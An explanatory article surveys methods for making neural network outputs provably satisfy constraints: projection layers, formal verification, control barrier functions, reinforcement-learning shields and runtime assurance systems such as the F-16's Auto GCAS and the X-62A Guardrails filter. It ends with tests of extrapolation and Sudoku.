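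HardNet++ provably shrinks the violation by at least a fixed proportion at each step if the constraints are sufficiently smooth and the violated ones do not become nearly redundant. Enough steps will therefore meet any chosen tolerance. In the paper's test, the network planned a wheeled robot's route around an obstacle from 100 starting points. A measure of the robot's distance from the obstacle had to be at least 1. After 500 steps, the lowest value was about 0.994 with HardNet++, 0.934 with DC3 and 0.955 with a soft penalty. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, while HardNet++ was off by up to 0.058.

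If engineers know the largest error that can remain, they can guarantee the original limit by enforcing a slightly stricter one. This does not work for an equality constraint, which leaves no room for a margin.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, start the layer's steps at the centre of the feasible set instead of at the network's raw output. They prove that every step stays inside the set if it is shaped like an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. The layer can therefore stop after any number of steps without breaking the constraint, and further steps only bring the result closer to the raw output.

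A feasible set may also consist of separate pieces. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two steering commands leads straight into it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles sets made of several flat-sided regions. A second network is trained to estimate which region is closest to the raw output, and the layer then projects onto that region. If the estimate is wrong, the car may take a longer route than necessary, but its steering command is still permitted. The proof requires at least one region to be non-empty for every input. The layer rules out empty regions by calculation, without relying on the second network. However, a small change in the input can switch the chosen region and make the output jump.

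### Proving a rule instead of correcting each output

Engineers can also choose the network's parameters so that its outputs need no correction when it runs. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

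Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit either passes its input on or returns zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass their input on and which return zero, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, so Reluplex rules out large groups at once and splits the problem into cases only when it has to.

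For 42 of the 45 networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input on which a network broke a different rule, about when it may change its earlier advice. Some checks ran out of time. These networks have become a standard test for verification software, and later tools check them much faster, but many modern networks are thousands of times larger.

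*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) designs the network to be easy to verify. A large network turns the input into a list of numbers, z, and a simple linear layer turns z into the output. Between the two, a step clips each number in z to a range. Two much simpler models set the ends of that range.

The proof can then ignore the large network, because if the final layer obeys the rule for every z within the range, so does the whole system. The range may include values that the large network never produces, so the final layer can fail this check even when the whole system cannot break the rule.

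During training, the algorithm searches for a value of z that breaks the rule and changes the final layer just enough to fix the violation. At the end of training, it repeats this until it finds no more violations or reaches a limit on the number of attempts. If it reaches the limit, the network is not guaranteed to satisfy the rule. Every model in the study passed this final check. As with other forms of verification, developers who retrain the network must repeat the check.

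The same study shows that clean training data are not enough. Francobaldi and Lombardi corrected all the training examples to obey the rules, then trained an ordinary network on them. On artificial tasks with randomly generated rules, that network still broke the rules on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases.

DeepSaDe, the method of Goyal and colleagues, uses a constraint solver to choose the parameters of the last layer and ordinary training for the other layers. Its proof covers only inputs within a bounded range, which developers can set from the smallest and largest values in the training data.

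| Method | Constraints | How far it satisfies them |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, softmax, non-negative weights | Simple limits, fixed totals, outputs that never fall as an input rises | Exactly |
| HardNet-Aff | Linear, with no more rows than outputs | Exactly |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear constraints | Exactly |
| ShardNet | A choice of several flat-sided regions | Exactly in theory; within the optimiser's tolerance in practice |
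| Polynomial safety layer | One ellipse-shaped region | Exactly, after any number of steps |
| HardNet++ | Smooth curved constraints | In the limit; within any chosen tolerance after enough steps |
| DC3 | Linear or curved | Equalities by calculation; inequalities in the limit if linear, with no general guarantee if curved |
| SMLE | Rules of the form "if the input is like this, the output must be like that" | Exactly, if the final check succeeds |
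| DeepSaDe | Similar rules over a bounded range of inputs | Exactly within that range |
| Verification after training | Rules that the software can express | Exactly for the parameters and inputs checked |

### Why a projection can stop a network from learning

Training makes small changes to the parameters that reduce the error. A projection layer can prevent these changes from affecting the final output. Suppose a layer caps an output at 5, the raw output is 7, and the correct answer is 3. Lowering the raw output to 6.9 still gives a final output of 5, so the error stays the same and gives training no signal to lower the raw output. The network can get stuck at 5 even though 3 is allowed.

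Min and Azizan produced this effect with a network whose second output could not exceed 0.9. When they trained it on a single example with small steps, learning stopped at the boundary. Larger steps fixed this, as did a second example, whose training signal moved the shared parameters. They think the failure is rare in practice because developers train on many examples at once. Developers can also start training with the layer off and use a soft penalty until most raw outputs are feasible. Min and Azizan did this for the first 100 rounds of the 100-variable experiment.

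Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, address the problem by changing the geometry of the layer. They choose a point inside the feasible set and pull every raw output towards it along a straight line, in such a way that any change in the raw output also changes the final output. However, the final output can approach the boundary of the set but never reach it. This is a drawback when the best answer lies exactly on the boundary, as when a company should spend its whole budget. The layer also shifts raw outputs that already satisfied the constraint.

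A simpler remedy is to penalise errors in the raw output as well. Findeisen and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly through mazes by copying an expert controller. They penalised errors in the corrected command and, with a tenth of the weight, errors in the network's raw output.

They also tested whether the layer has to be present during training. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights if it had trained with the layer, and in 60 if they added the layer afterwards. With the full set of about 83,000 examples, it reached its goal in 96 flights if it had trained with the layer, and in 102 if they added it afterwards. The drone never touched a wall in any of these flights, whether or not it had trained with the layer. Zhao and colleagues had a similar failure with CAffNet when they attached their layer to a network that had trained without it, and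 their simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle.

### Rules about yes-or-no outputs

Rules about labels cause a different problem, because a label is either present or absent, so the layer cannot adjust it gradually. Suppose a model assigns labels A, B and C to an image with scores of 3, 2 and 2, and A may not appear with either of the others. If the layer keeps A because it has the highest score, it must drop B and C, and the total is 3. Keeping B and C gives a total of 4, but the layer has to compare combinations of labels to find this one.

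Finding the best permitted combination of many labels with many forbidden pairs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. If the rules only forbid pairs, finding some permitted combination is easy, because the layer can delete labels until no conflict remains. If the rules also require certain labels, finding any permitted combination can be hard.

Francobaldi and Lombardi compared running times on five public datasets. Correcting each prediction optimally made the model up to about 8,000 times slower. SMLE was only about twice as slow as an ordinary network, because the difficult computation was done during training. Correction can be much faster in other applications. In ROAD-R, for example, it added very little time.

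### When rounding breaks the proof

The proofs behind these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Neural networks often use single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. If the limit is y ≤ 5 and the raw output is 100,000,000, the projection formula subtracts the excess, 99,999,995. Near 100 million, single precision can store only multiples of 8, so the computer rounds the excess to 99,999,992. The layer then returns 8, which breaks the limit.

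A raw output that large would be unusual, but the guarantee is supposed to cover every raw output. For a single limit, the engineer can avoid the problem by taking the smaller of y and 5, since comparing two numbers involves no rounding. Limits on sums are harder to guarantee. Even in double precision, which stores about 16 digits, a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004, slightly more than a limit of 0.3. Such an error is harmless in most physical systems, and a small safety margin covers it if engineers can bound its size. Equality constraints again allow no margin, so a softmax's outputs may add up to slightly more or less than 1.

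Papers differ in how they handle numerical error. Findeisen and colleagues report that their drone's commands met the constraint "to numerical tolerance". Francobaldi and Lombardi allow for the tolerances of their optimisation software but leave rounding errors to future work. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been too slow.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, showed that rounding can invalidate a published form of proof. They studied image classifiers and a verifier meant to determine whether a small change to an image's pixels could alter the classifier's answer. They adjusted the brightness of images until they only just passed the verifier, then searched among the permitted changes. For some images, they found a change that made the network give the wrong answer, although the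 verifier had ruled this out. Ordinary use would seldom produce such a case, but an attacker could search for one in the same way.

Verification software can allow for rounding by making every intermediate range slightly wider, but it can then prove less. It must also match the arithmetic of the computer that will run the network, because the order of additions affects the result. In single precision, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 3 from left to right gives 3, but adding the last two numbers first gives 0.

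## How does a limit on each action keep a machine safe over time?

A projection layer checks one output at a time, but a moving machine can obey every limit on its outputs and still crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no force its brakes can deliver will prevent the crash. The controller needed to slow the car earlier, when it was further from the wall and no limit required it to slow down.

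To prevent this, engineers have to limit each action according to where it leads. They need to know the machine's state, meaning the numbers (such as position and speed) that determine what it can do next. They also need a model of how each action changes the state.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

The safe set excludes states that already break the requirement and states from which the machine can no longer avoid breaking it. The car in the example is outside the safe set, although it has not touched the wall. Engineers describe the set with a function h that is zero or positive for safe states and negative for all others. The set is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts inside it never leaves.

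In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found a test for forward invariance: h must never be falling at the moment when it equals zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a modern version that applies throughout the safe set. In its simplest form, it is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number, called the gain, that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h gets closer to zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the machine always has at least one action that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function. Any controller that sticks to such actions, and whose commands do not jump abruptly, keeps the machine in the safe set.

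Suppose a robot is driving towards a fixed obstacle at distance d and must stay at least 2 metres away. Then h = d − 2. If the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

−v ≥ −0.5(d − 2)

v ≤ 0.5(d − 2)

At 12 metres the robot may travel at up to 5 metres per second, at 6 metres it may travel at up to 2, and at 2 metres it has to stop. A robot that always drives at the limit covers about 39% of the remaining distance to the 2-metre line each second, so it keeps getting closer to the line without crossing it.

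The condition also corrects small errors. If a gust of wind pushes the robot to 1 metre from the obstacle, h is −1 and the formula gives v ≤ −0.5, so the robot has to back away at half a metre per second or more.

### Limited brakes and the backup controller

The robot in this example can change its speed instantly, which no real vehicle can do. If a car's brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. At 20 m/s, that is 40 metres.

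The earlier speed limit does not account for this. It would allow the car to travel at 30 m/s when it is 62 metres from the obstacle, but a car at that speed needs 90 metres to stop. The car would obey the limit up to that point and then be unable to avoid a crash.

A better function subtracts the stopping distance as well as the 2-metre gap:

h = d − 2 − v²/10

This is the distance that would be left, beyond the required 2-metre gap, if the car braked as hard as possible now. At 20 m/s, it reaches zero when the car is 42 metres from the obstacle. At 41 metres, the car is still far from the obstacle but can no longer stop in time to keep the gap.

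If the car slows at a rate b, the new h changes at the rate −v + vb/5. With the same gain of 0.5, the barrier condition becomes

b ≥ 5 × (1 − 0.5h/v)

For a car travelling at 20 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 82 m | 40 m | None |
| 62 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 52 m | 10 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 42 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

The required braking never exceeds 5 m/s² while h is zero or positive, so the brakes can always deliver it. In practice the filter has to act slightly earlier than the table shows, because a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres between checks if the filter checks it ten times a second.

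The new function works because it assumes a particular escape manoeuvre, braking as hard as possible, which serves as the car's backup controller. Ames and colleagues show how to build a barrier function from almost any such manoeuvre. For each state, a computer calculates what would happen if the machine began the manoeuvre there, and h is the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. For the braking car, the margin is smallest when the car comes to rest, which gives the formula above.

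A computer can simulate only a limited stretch of time, so the manoeuvre also has to end in a state the machine can stay in. A car can stop. For an aircraft, which cannot, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of returning to level flight.

The filter lets an action through only if the backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. At the next check, either the new action passes the same test or the machine starts the backup manoeuvre, which the previous check showed to be safe. The machine therefore always has a safe action available, as long as it starts in the safe set and the model is right.

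The choice of manoeuvre determines how cautious the filter is. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle, cannot stop in time, but it may be able to swerve. A filter that relies only on braking will keep the car out of that position. Engineers would ideally use the largest safe set that any manoeuvre allows, but the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows.

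Some researchers therefore train a neural network to represent h. Chung and Kousik warn that the network's errors can break the guarantee unless somebody accounts for them. They check the trained network with a method that can give a definite answer in every case, and repair the network where it fails. This produced safe sets more than three times as large as those from an earlier verification method. Their tests used double integrators, idealised machines that respond to a push without friction, and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

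### Removing unsafe actions from a list

Some machines choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. For these machines, a computer can work out in advance which actions to allow in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed a safety filter of this kind, which they call a shield, for reinforcement learning (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

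One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The software has to learn to save energy by choosing when to open the inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and people draw off between 0 and 1.

The shield does not let the software open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve can let in 6 litres before it may close again. If nobody draws water, the level rises from 93 to 99 litres, just within the limit. The tank can also lose 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed, so when the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres.

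To find these limits, the computer treats the problem as a game between the software and its surroundings, with 602 possible positions:

1. It marks every position in which the tank has already broken a rule.
2. It marks every position in which each available action could lead to a marked position, given the worst flows of water that the model allows.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more positions to mark.
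4. In each remaining position, it removes the actions that could lead to a marked one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the software never breaks the rules if the surroundings behave as the model describes, and that the shield removes no more actions than necessary, given what the model leaves uncertain. The model can be rough, and here it needs only the ranges of the two flows. But if a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

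A shield can show the software only the safe actions, or it can let the software choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. The second method works even with software that is already trained. Either way, the software is safe while it learns. A penalty cannot ensure this, because it teaches the software to avoid a mistake only after the software has made one. With replacement, however, the software may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

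Building the model used to take expert work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates it automatically for small simulated grid worlds. In one world, the software has to reach a goal on slippery ground without falling into lava. The tool calculates the probability of ever reaching the lava, and users choose the threshold that the shield applies. There may be no completely safe route on slippery ground, so a shield like this limits the risk instead of eliminating it. The tool can build its model from the simulator, but somebody has to take measurements to model a real machine.

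### Runtime assurance

Shields and barrier functions are both forms of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor supervises an unverified controller. The monitor checks whether each action the controller proposes is safe in the machine's current state. If it isn't, the monitor changes the action or hands control to a backup controller.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complicated, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. When the controller is a neural network, this is a large advantage over verifying the network itself.

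The simplest monitors switch completely to a backup controller. The change can be abrupt, and the backup often abandons the task. Other monitors replace the proposed action with the closest permitted one. For many machines, the barrier condition is linear in the action, so these monitors can use the same projection formula as a network's final layer.

A runtime assurance filter keeps the machine out of certain bad states, but it does not ensure that the machine gets anything done. A car can obey every rule about collisions by staying parked. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. They also note that the guarantee fails if the real machine differs significantly from the model. Min and Azizan object that a separate filter often makes the machine perform worse because the network is trained without it.

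### HardNet's obstacle experiment

Min and Azizan tested this objection by building the barrier condition into a network's final layer. A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a target while avoiding two oval obstacles. The robot controlled its forward and angular acceleration. Acceleration does not change position immediately, so the barrier function for each obstacle combined the distance to the obstacle with how fast that distance was changing.

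All the methods started from the same simple controller, which ignored the obstacles. The conventional filter changed each of the controller's commands as little as possible. The networks learned a correction to add to those commands, and training minimised a penalty for the whole route, which depended mainly on the robot's distance from its target.

| Method | Average cost | Largest violation | Run time (milliseconds) | Training time (minutes) |
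|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 | 256 |
| Soft penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 | 255 |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.71 | 638 |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 2.71 | 370 |
| Conventional filter | 948 | 0 | 579.29 | None |

HardNet-Aff met the barrier condition at every step, and its cost was 8% higher than the soft penalty's and 45% lower than the filter's. The filter did badly because it accounted only for the current moment, so it could not make a small detour early on to shorten the overall route. It would probably have done better with a controller that already accounted for the obstacles, so the result is stronger evidence for training with the constraint in place than against filters in general.

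The violations in the table measure how far the robot broke the barrier condition, which is stricter than avoiding collisions, so a robot can violate it without hitting anything. In the sample routes that Min and Azizan show, the robots with the soft penalty and with DC3 also seem to avoid the obstacles. HardNet-Aff adds a proof that covers other starting points.

The network learned only the correction to the commands. Min and Azizan wrote the barrier functions by hand and used the same equations of motion for the constraint and the simulation. They set no limits on acceleration, so the robot never faced the problem of the car with weak brakes. Adding such limits would be difficult, because the layer's proof holds only if there are no more constrained quantities than outputs, and the two obstacles already take up both outputs.

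### Auto GCAS

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US F-16 fighter jets have carried since 2014. It helps prevent crashes in which pilots fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they have passed out or become disoriented. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

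Auto GCAS monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a collision, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of that fall, the jet would have fallen at least another 900 feet for each second of delay.

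*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) states that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning or neural network. The unverified controller is the human pilot, and proving things about a pilot's behaviour is as hard as proving them about a neural network's. The system is therefore good evidence that a simple monitor can safely overrule a complicated controller, but it does not show how well this works when the controller is a neural network.

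Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division repeated these figures in December when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The saves alone cannot confirm that number, because even if Auto GCAS had never failed, 12 successes in 12 attempts would show with 95% confidence only that it works at least 78% of the time.

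Pilots would not accept a system that often interrupted them for no reason. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) calls interventions "nuisances" if they are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so Auto GCAS waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up. It then has to pull up sharply, because a sharper pull-up needs less height. Waiting also leaves less room for errors in the system's estimates of height, speed and terrain.

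The system must also stay inactive in some situations, which leaves the aircraft unprotected. Hobbs and colleagues list landing, refuelling, flying slowly, flying with the nose at a steep angle to the airflow, and flying with a failed subsystem. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install Auto GCAS. One of them had become disoriented on a landing approach, so the system might not have saved him even if his jet had carried it.

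Auto GCAS has spread to other aircraft despite these limits. It reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet. It does not prevent collisions between aircraft. The Air Force has developed a separate system for that.

### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 modified for testing flight software. In 2023, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, software trained by machine learning flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit, ready to take over.

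Singletary and colleagues have since used the same aircraft to test Guardrails, a safety filter based on barrier functions. They ran 14 test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The filter had to enforce limits on the jet's altitude, its g-forces, and where it could fly, as well as combinations of these. As far as they know, nobody had used a barrier-function controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

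Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and works out how close the manoeuvre would come to a limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is well within its limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1, and at 1 the backup has full control. Control therefore passes to the backup gradually, whereas Auto GCAS takes over all at once. Mixing the commands also takes less computation than a standard barrier-function filter, which has to calculate how a small change in the current state would affect the whole simulated manoeuvre. That calculation takes too long for a detailed model of an aircraft.

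The aircraft stayed within its limits in all 14 scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human flew every scenario, and engineers specified the filter's aircraft model, limits and backup manoeuvres in advance. Singletary and colleagues also present Guardrails as a way to supervise AI pilots, and its guarantee does not depend on who or what gives the commands. But the flights did not test it with a learned pilot, which might give commands that no human would think of trying.

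## What does the guarantee cover when inputs are unlike the training data?

A hard constraint on a model's output, like the X-62A's safety filter, does not depend on inputs resembling the training data. Unlike a conformal bound, it still holds for out-of-distribution inputs.

The constraint does not determine which feasible output is right. The model's output within the feasible set depends on its training, which may be a poor guide on an unfamiliar input, even if the sensors report that input correctly.

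The proof behind a constraint also has assumptions, and these can hold throughout the training data but fail elsewhere. Min and Azizan give an example in which two outputs must satisfy

x × y₁ + (x − 1) × y₂ = 1

One way to enforce this is to have the network predict y₂ and then calculate y₁ from it, which means dividing by x. This method works on any training set that leaves out x = 0 but fails if that input appears later. Having the network predict y₁ instead causes the same failure at x = 1. A projection layer works at both points because it only requires that x and x − 1 are not both zero.

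### Three limits on the error

Let y* be the right answer for an input x, and let y be the model's output, which lies in the feasible set C(x). If the right answer also satisfies the constraints, both points are in the set. They can be no further apart than the set's diameter D(x), the largest distance between any two of its points:

‖y − y*‖ ≤ D(x)

This limit applies to any compliant output, even from an untrained network. If the set is unbounded, its diameter is infinite, so the limit is useless.

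A projection layer adds a second limit. Suppose the feasible set is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the layer replaces a raw output u with the nearest permitted point P(u), and the right answer is in the set, then

‖P(u) − y*‖ ≤ ‖u − y*‖

Min and Azizan prove that the correction never makes an answer worse, however different the input is from the training data. They draw a triangle with corners at u, P(u) and y*. Because the set is convex, the angle at P(u) is at least 90 degrees, so the side opposite it, from u to y*, is the longest. P(u) is therefore at least as close to y* as u is.

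Both conditions matter. Suppose a car must pass at least 1 metre to the left or right of a point on the road, so the feasible set has two separate pieces. The correct position is 1 metre to the left, but the network outputs 0.1 metres to the right. Moving the output to the nearest permitted position, 1 metre to the right, increases the error from 1.1 metres to 2 metres.

The guarantee can also fail when a layer moves the output to a permitted point other than the nearest one, as HardNet-Aff sometimes does. In the earlier example with limits on y₁ and y₁ + y₂, it moved [3; −1] to [1; 1] instead of [1; −1]. If the right answer is [1; −2], this move raises the error from about 2.24 to 3, while moving to the nearest point would have reduced it to 1.

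If the right answer breaks the constraints, the error has a minimum instead:

‖y − y*‖ ≥ distance from y* to C(x)

More data cannot reduce the error below this distance, because no choice of parameters lets the model give the right answer.

For example, a model might predict how far the car ahead will travel in the next few seconds. The car is moving at 20 m/s, and engineers have assumed that it cannot speed up or slow down at more than 5 m/s².

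| Time ahead | Permitted predictions | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.975 to 2.025 m | 0.05 m |
| 1 second | 17.5 to 22.5 m | 5 m |
| 5 seconds | 40 to 162.5 m | 122.5 m |

The constraint almost determines the prediction for a tenth of a second ahead. Even a network with random parameters would be right to within 5 centimetres, including in snow, where cars have less grip and are less able to exceed the assumed limit. For five seconds ahead, the same constraint allows the model to predict that the car will stop or that it will accelerate to 45 m/s, so any useful accuracy at that range has to come from training.

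Suppose the car ahead has better brakes than the engineers assumed and slows at 9 m/s². It travels only 15.5 metres in the first second. The model cannot predict less than 17.5 metres, so it overestimates the distance by at least 2 metres, which is dangerous for the car behind.

Many requirements are closer to the five-second case. For example, the diabetes rule allows a model to predict a 0% risk at every time horizon, or a 100% risk at every one.

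### HardNet's extrapolation test

Min and Azizan tested how much a constraint can help where there are no training data. They trained networks to learn a function of one number from 50 examples between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them on inputs from −2 to 2, so 40% of the test range had no examples. For every input, they also supplied a limit on one side of the right answer. At x = 2, for instance, the right answer is −2, and the output could not exceed −1.5.

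The table gives averages over five runs. The last column comes from a second experiment in which the training examples covered the whole range.

| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Mean squared error with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 |
| Soft penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 |
| HardNet-Aff | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |

When the training data left out part of the input range, HardNet-Aff had less than a tenth of the plain network's error. When the data covered the full range, HardNet-Aff had no advantage in accuracy, although the other methods still broke the limits in places.

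The layer helped because the other networks tended to err on the forbidden side, where a projection moves the output to the limit, and the limits were close to the right answers. The diameter does not explain the improvement, because each limit applied on one side only, and the layer would have allowed an output of −1,000 at x = 2. The published formulas imply that a model that was exactly right between −1.2 and 1.2 and returned the limit everywhere else would have a mean squared error of about 0.16, the same as HardNet-Aff's. Most of the accuracy on unseen inputs may therefore have come from the limits rather than from what the network learned.

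The designers could write good limits for the unseen region because they had invented the function. Engineers who have no data about a region may not know the right rule for it either. In this experiment, the correct output is negative beyond x = 1.6 but zero or more for every x between −1.2 and 1.2, so someone looking only at the training examples might have concluded that it is never negative. A layer enforcing that rule would be wrong by at least 2 at x = 2, no matter how much the model was trained.

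The soft penalty could also have done better. Min and Azizan applied it only at the training points, so it did not penalize violations elsewhere. A penalty needs inputs and a rule but not correct outputs, so developers who know the rule for an unseen region can apply the penalty there too. This would make the accuracy comparison fairer, though the trained network could still break the rule.

In a third experiment, the networks were trained on only ten examples, spread over the whole range, and for most inputs the output had both an upper and a lower limit. HardNet-Aff again had no violations, and its results varied less between runs. But even with so few examples, the rules did not make it more accurate on average. Its error was 0.15, against 0.14 for the plain network and 0.15 for the soft penalty.

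### Sudoku, where obeying the rules is enough

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9 × 9 grid with some digits given as clues. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A properly made puzzle has exactly one solution, so the feasible set is a single point with a diameter of zero, and any completed grid that matches the clues and obeys the rules must be the correct solution.

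Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use Sudoku to argue that neural networks should not have to enforce strict rules by themselves. They want symbolic software, which works directly with written rules, to check or produce every answer when the rules are explicit and quick to check, and breaking them has serious consequences. They accept that a network's layers are enough for simpler constraints, such as probabilities that add up to 1. They are concerned with puzzles, timetables and similar problems, where many yes-or-no choices interact.

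Their main evidence comes from a Sudoku test in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which introduced the AKOrN network. The training puzzles had 31 to 42 clues, and the harder test puzzles had 17 to 34. According to *C-voting* (2026), which uses the same data, there were 9,000 training puzzles. The rules stayed the same, so the test isolates the effect of a distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use.

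| Model | Puzzles solved, 31 to 42 clues | Puzzles solved, 17 to 34 clues |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| Standard transformer | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| RRN | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN | 100% | 89.5% |

SATNet is the most surprising failure because its designers built it to learn logical rules. It represents true and false as points on a continuous scale, which makes training possible, and then rounds them at the end. Kong and colleagues argue that this rounding reintroduces violations. SATNet's score on familiar puzzles barely predicted how badly it would do on unfamiliar ones.

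AKOrN simulates a network of oscillators that synchronize with one another. It did much better partly because it could use more computation on each puzzle. Running the simulation for longer raised its score on the harder puzzles from 17% to 52%. To reach 89.5%, it ran 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting points and returned the answer with the lowest "energy", a measure of how well the oscillators had settled. On puzzles with a single solution, the remaining 10.5% of answers must have broken a rule or changed a clue.

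Kong and colleagues contrast these models with NeurASP, in which a neural network reads the digits from a picture of the puzzle and a conventional solver fills in the grid using rules written by people. They report that NeurASP needed only 25 training examples and that its grids always satisfied the rules, given the digits it had read. NeurASP can still solve the wrong puzzle if the network misreads a clue.

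### Is the comparison fair?

NeurASP's network learned to read digits, not to solve Sudoku, and the solver would have worked equally well without it on a typed puzzle. Kong and colleagues note that Tdoku, an ordinary Sudoku program with no learned parts, takes about 2.7 millionths of a second per puzzle. They accept that NeurASP and the purely neural models have different tasks, but argue that this is the advantage of writing down the rules, since the network then has an easier job. That is a good reason to write down rules that people know, but weaker evidence about whether a network can learn rules that nobody has given it.

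A solver can use rules that a system has learned from data. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) describes a system that learned the rules of Sudoku from solved puzzles and passed them to a solver. After about four minutes of training, it solved all 1,000 test puzzles in every run, although each had only 17 clues, the fewest a puzzle with a single solution can have. The training puzzles had 17 to 34 clues, so this did not test distribution shift. But once a system has learned the rules exactly, a complete solver will find the right answer with any number of clues.

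Better training data also removes much of the failure. RRN, which passes messages between the cells of the grid, solved 28.6% of the harder puzzles in the AKOrN comparison. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that RRN scores 98.9% when trained on 180,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 clues, so both the amount and the kind of data differed. Kong and colleagues write that RRN used 216,000 examples and still did very badly on puzzles unlike its training data. They appear to have mixed up two versions of the model, because the large dataset already contains puzzles with very few clues.

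Kong and colleagues also say that a purely neural system would prove them wrong if it broke the rules on less than 1% of puzzles in a shifted test specified in advance. The system would have to run without a solver or rule checker, and its design could not enforce the rules.

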